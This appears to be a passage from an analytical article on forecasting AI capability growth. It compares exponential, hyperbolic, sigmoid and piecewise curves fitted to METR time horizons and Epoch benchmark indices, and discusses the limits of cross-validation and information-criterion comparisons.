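Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window evaluation. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the Epoch index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave each curve at least four or five initial points. The researchers calculated errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, which prevented them from picking one that favoured a particular curve. They also prepared each data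 set in four ways, for example using only record-setting systems or only the main releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

The reasoning split did best on the Epoch index, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. This model has a one-off jump when reasoning systems appear, after which their trend is about two to three times as steep as that of other systems. On WeirdML, the single line did best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under WeirdML's tight limits, but notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so a change would be hard to detect.

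To test how secure each ranking was, Epoch ranked the curves again after dropping one observation at a time or, in a daily series, one block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as near-best. With 20 or fewer observations, beating the winner once is enough. On each of the three accelerating measures, several accelerating curves besides the winner also performed well, so the study supports acceleration much more firmly than any particular rate of growth.

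Epoch describes the sets as approximate. They show whether a ranking depends on one unusual release, but all the trials share nearly the same history. A second history with the same underlying trend could differ from this one far more than the trials differ from each other.

### A split drawn with hindsight

The piecewise line and the reasoning split both allow progress to change speed, but they differ in how the date of the change is chosen. For the piecewise line, BIC determines whether to include a breakpoint. The search for a breakpoint can't detect a change until several later systems have come out, and the scores reflect this delay if Epoch repeated the search in every window.

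The reasoning split requires no search because the researchers already knew that reasoning systems had arrived and that progress had sped up around the same time. Epoch AI had previously estimated that growth in the best index score became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning system, o1-preview, in September 2024. A forecaster in June 2024, when the first index window ends, would have had no reasoning systems to fit a second line to and little reason to set one aside for future systems.

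Held-out data can still test the two lines once both exist. The lines seem to extrapolate well over six months, which is better evidence than a close fit. But the test cannot show that a forecaster would have thought of the split in time, because whoever runs it already knows about the split, just as an economist today already knows about the 2008 financial crisis. It also cannot show whether another such change is coming. To use the split, a forecaster also has to know which kind of system will set the next record.

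The break in the index is estimated at April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so reasoning may not fully explain it. Epoch acknowledges that several changes happened within a few months, including more computation when models answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts.

Scores from after the split was proposed are a cleaner test. For a rough version, we can fit lines to the record scores in Epoch's data up to November 2025 and extend them to the end of September 2026. The line for reasoning systems gives 166, while a single line through all the records since March 2022 gives 159. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by October, scored 166. This favours acceleration, but starting the single line in 2023 raises its forecast to 163, and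 other accelerating curves would also have given higher forecasts than the single line, so one new record isn't enough to choose among these curves.

People who extended the older trend in METR's horizon also guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that started from a horizon of about five hours in early 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, the forecaster considered this an underestimate.

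### Exponential or hyperbolic growth, by AICc

METR's original 2025 paper found that an exponential fitted its time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In early 2026, the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared the exponential and the hyperbola again with AICc and added a second measure of capability.

The second measure compares AI with people. METR had paid people to attempt its tasks, and they also succeeded less often on longer ones. For both AI and people, we can write the log odds of success on a task of length *d* as α + β log₂ *d*, where β is negative. The human-relative horizon is the length at which the two curves cross:

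log₂(horizon) = (α for people − α for AI) / (β for AI − β for people)

The AI system is more reliable than people below that length and less reliable above it. As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon can become very large. The author considered this a theoretical reason to expect hyperbolic growth.

The Akaike weights were:

| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
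| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The first row corresponds to an AICc difference of only 0.4, which is practically a tie, and the second to a difference of about 9, close to what Burnham and Anderson treat as decisive. The post counts two parameters for the exponential and three for the hyperbola, which seems to leave out the error variance. Including it would matter little here. With 13 AI systems, the exponential's weight in the first row would become about 0.65 and the hyperbola's weight in the second would become 0.98.

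The choice of data matters more. The author excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest systems, for plausible reasons. GPT-2 couldn't use the same software tools as later systems, so METR had filled in many of its results as zeros, and METR had tested a substitute for GPT-3 because the original was no longer available. But the author kept GPT-3.5, for which METR also used a substitute. The author warns that the weights are quite sensitive to such choices, which readers can't tell from a weight of 0.99 alone. The author also thought cross-validation might be better, since it relies less on assumptions, but decided it wasn't worth the effort with so few points.

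A deeper problem is that the human-relative horizon depends on the slope of each AI system's success curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results for that family. Giving every AI system the same slope predicted better than estimating a slope for each one, so the individual slopes were apparently too noisy to be worth estimating. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had made all its fitted slopes too shallow, and the LessWrong analysis appears to have used the earlier fits.

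The human-relative horizon is an unstable measure. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of −0.58, compared with −0.38 for people, and a horizon of 440 minutes. The next AI system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a slope of −0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author warned against taking this figure literally. If people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would have been 36 minutes, slightly shorter than its predecessor's 39.

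### The projection of human level

The hyperbola reached infinity around the middle of 2026, or on 2 September by the post's more exact estimate. Infinity means that AI is more reliable than METR's paid participants on tasks of every length. The date moved to December 2026 or April 2027 when the participants were assumed to be more capable or better motivated.

By the post's measure, Opus 4.5 had almost reached this point months ahead of the projection. But METR considered its participants poorly motivated for long tasks, and the curve fitted to their results implies that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks.

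In other tests from late 2026, AI systems fell short of human standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six systems on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

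These results measure different work from METR's older software tasks, so they don't refute the hyperbola as a description of those tasks. But they show that fitting the right curve to those tasks would not have been enough to predict when AI would reach human-level performance in general. Epoch similarly warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly.

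### Four curves with nearly the same leave-one-out score

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) analysed the individual task results with a Bayesian model. Each AI system has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of success. Ability follows one of four curves over time, though each system can be better or worse than the curve predicts. One of the four is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time of about 4.3 months.

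The curves' leave-one-out log scores differed by at most about 6, and their Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) were all about 0.067. But their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach two thresholds differ by years. The table gives average dates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
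| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A difference of 6 in log score corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1 under the Akaike formula, but it may still be small compared with its paired standard error. Moss treats the four fits as equally good and concludes that the forecaster has to choose between them using a prior.

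The scores could hardly have decided between the four curves anyway, because Moss left out individual task results. When one of GPT-5's results is missing, its results on all the other tasks still show how able it is, and the growth curve adds very little. Suppose the curve predicts a system's ability with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the system's other results estimate it with a standard error of 0.1. The combined estimate gives the curve a weight of only 4%, so four very different curves will predict the missing result almost equally well.

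As with the repeated blood-pressure readings, the test covers only AI systems that already appear in the data used to fit the model. To compare growth curves as forecasts, we would have to leave out all systems released after some date and predict all their results from their release dates alone. That would leave only a few independent tests, roughly one per system.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. This agrees with the nearly even AICc weights for the 50% horizon. Adding METR's older data brought the leave-one-out scores even closer together, to within about 3, but also revealed a bend in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well.

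### A curve that levels off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, with no penalty for the sigmoid's extra parameter. The comparison is also uneven because the curves were fitted on different scales. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizon itself and judged both curves on that scale, where the few longest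 horizons determine nearly all of the error. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 14,400 times as much as one on a one-minute horizon.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies a curve for basic ability by a curve for reasoning. The error was 204 with sigmoids for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials. But the two-part exponential model includes a single exponential as a special case, so it could have matched METR's 340 if it had been fitted to minimise this error. It did much worse because they fitted it to the task results instead. A ranking by these errors therefore partly reflects what each model was fitted to minimise.

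Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, say their data set was too small for held-out tests, and offer their model as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal. They also prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can grow roughly exponentially until the last sigmoid levels off. Progress could therefore plateau even after a long period of exponential growth, unless another breakthrough starts a new sigmoid.

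The single sigmoid soon failed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted curve's inflection point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that fits that result closely can't have a ceiling much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was about 12 hours. This is a large miss, even though METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime and its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

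The two-part model is harder to test with data from before about July 2026, because its forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until then and flatten afterwards. In November, METR reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau in the middle of the year. A later plateau remains possible because, as METR points out, early data hardly constrain a sigmoid's ceiling.

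### Better horizons, same question about growth

All these curves are fitted to horizons that are themselves estimates. In October, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tried to improve these estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

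They compared methods by five-fold cross-validation, keeping each of the 79 families of similar tasks within one fold. Four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons, and both of their new models had better average scores than the shared-slope method in all 12. These comparisons are not independent because they use the same predictions. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most.

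This cross-validation suits its purpose of predicting how known AI systems do on new families of tasks. It doesn't test any growth curve, and Nguyen and Fithian emphasise that the fit doesn't use release dates. But their result affects what a growth curve means. A system that moves from 4 to 15 minutes has improved less than its rise on METR's chart suggests, so part of the apparent progress in the GPT-4 era may come from the choice of scale. When they plotted estimated ability instead of the horizon, and rescaled it to match, the chart was almost identical to METR's original.

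Uncertainty about human completion times has a similar effect on the horizons. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule that out.

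Longer tasks may make it harder to choose between the curves. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which adds tasks estimated to take people far longer. The curves differ most at these lengths, but few people have been timed completing such tasks, so an error in the estimated times could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.
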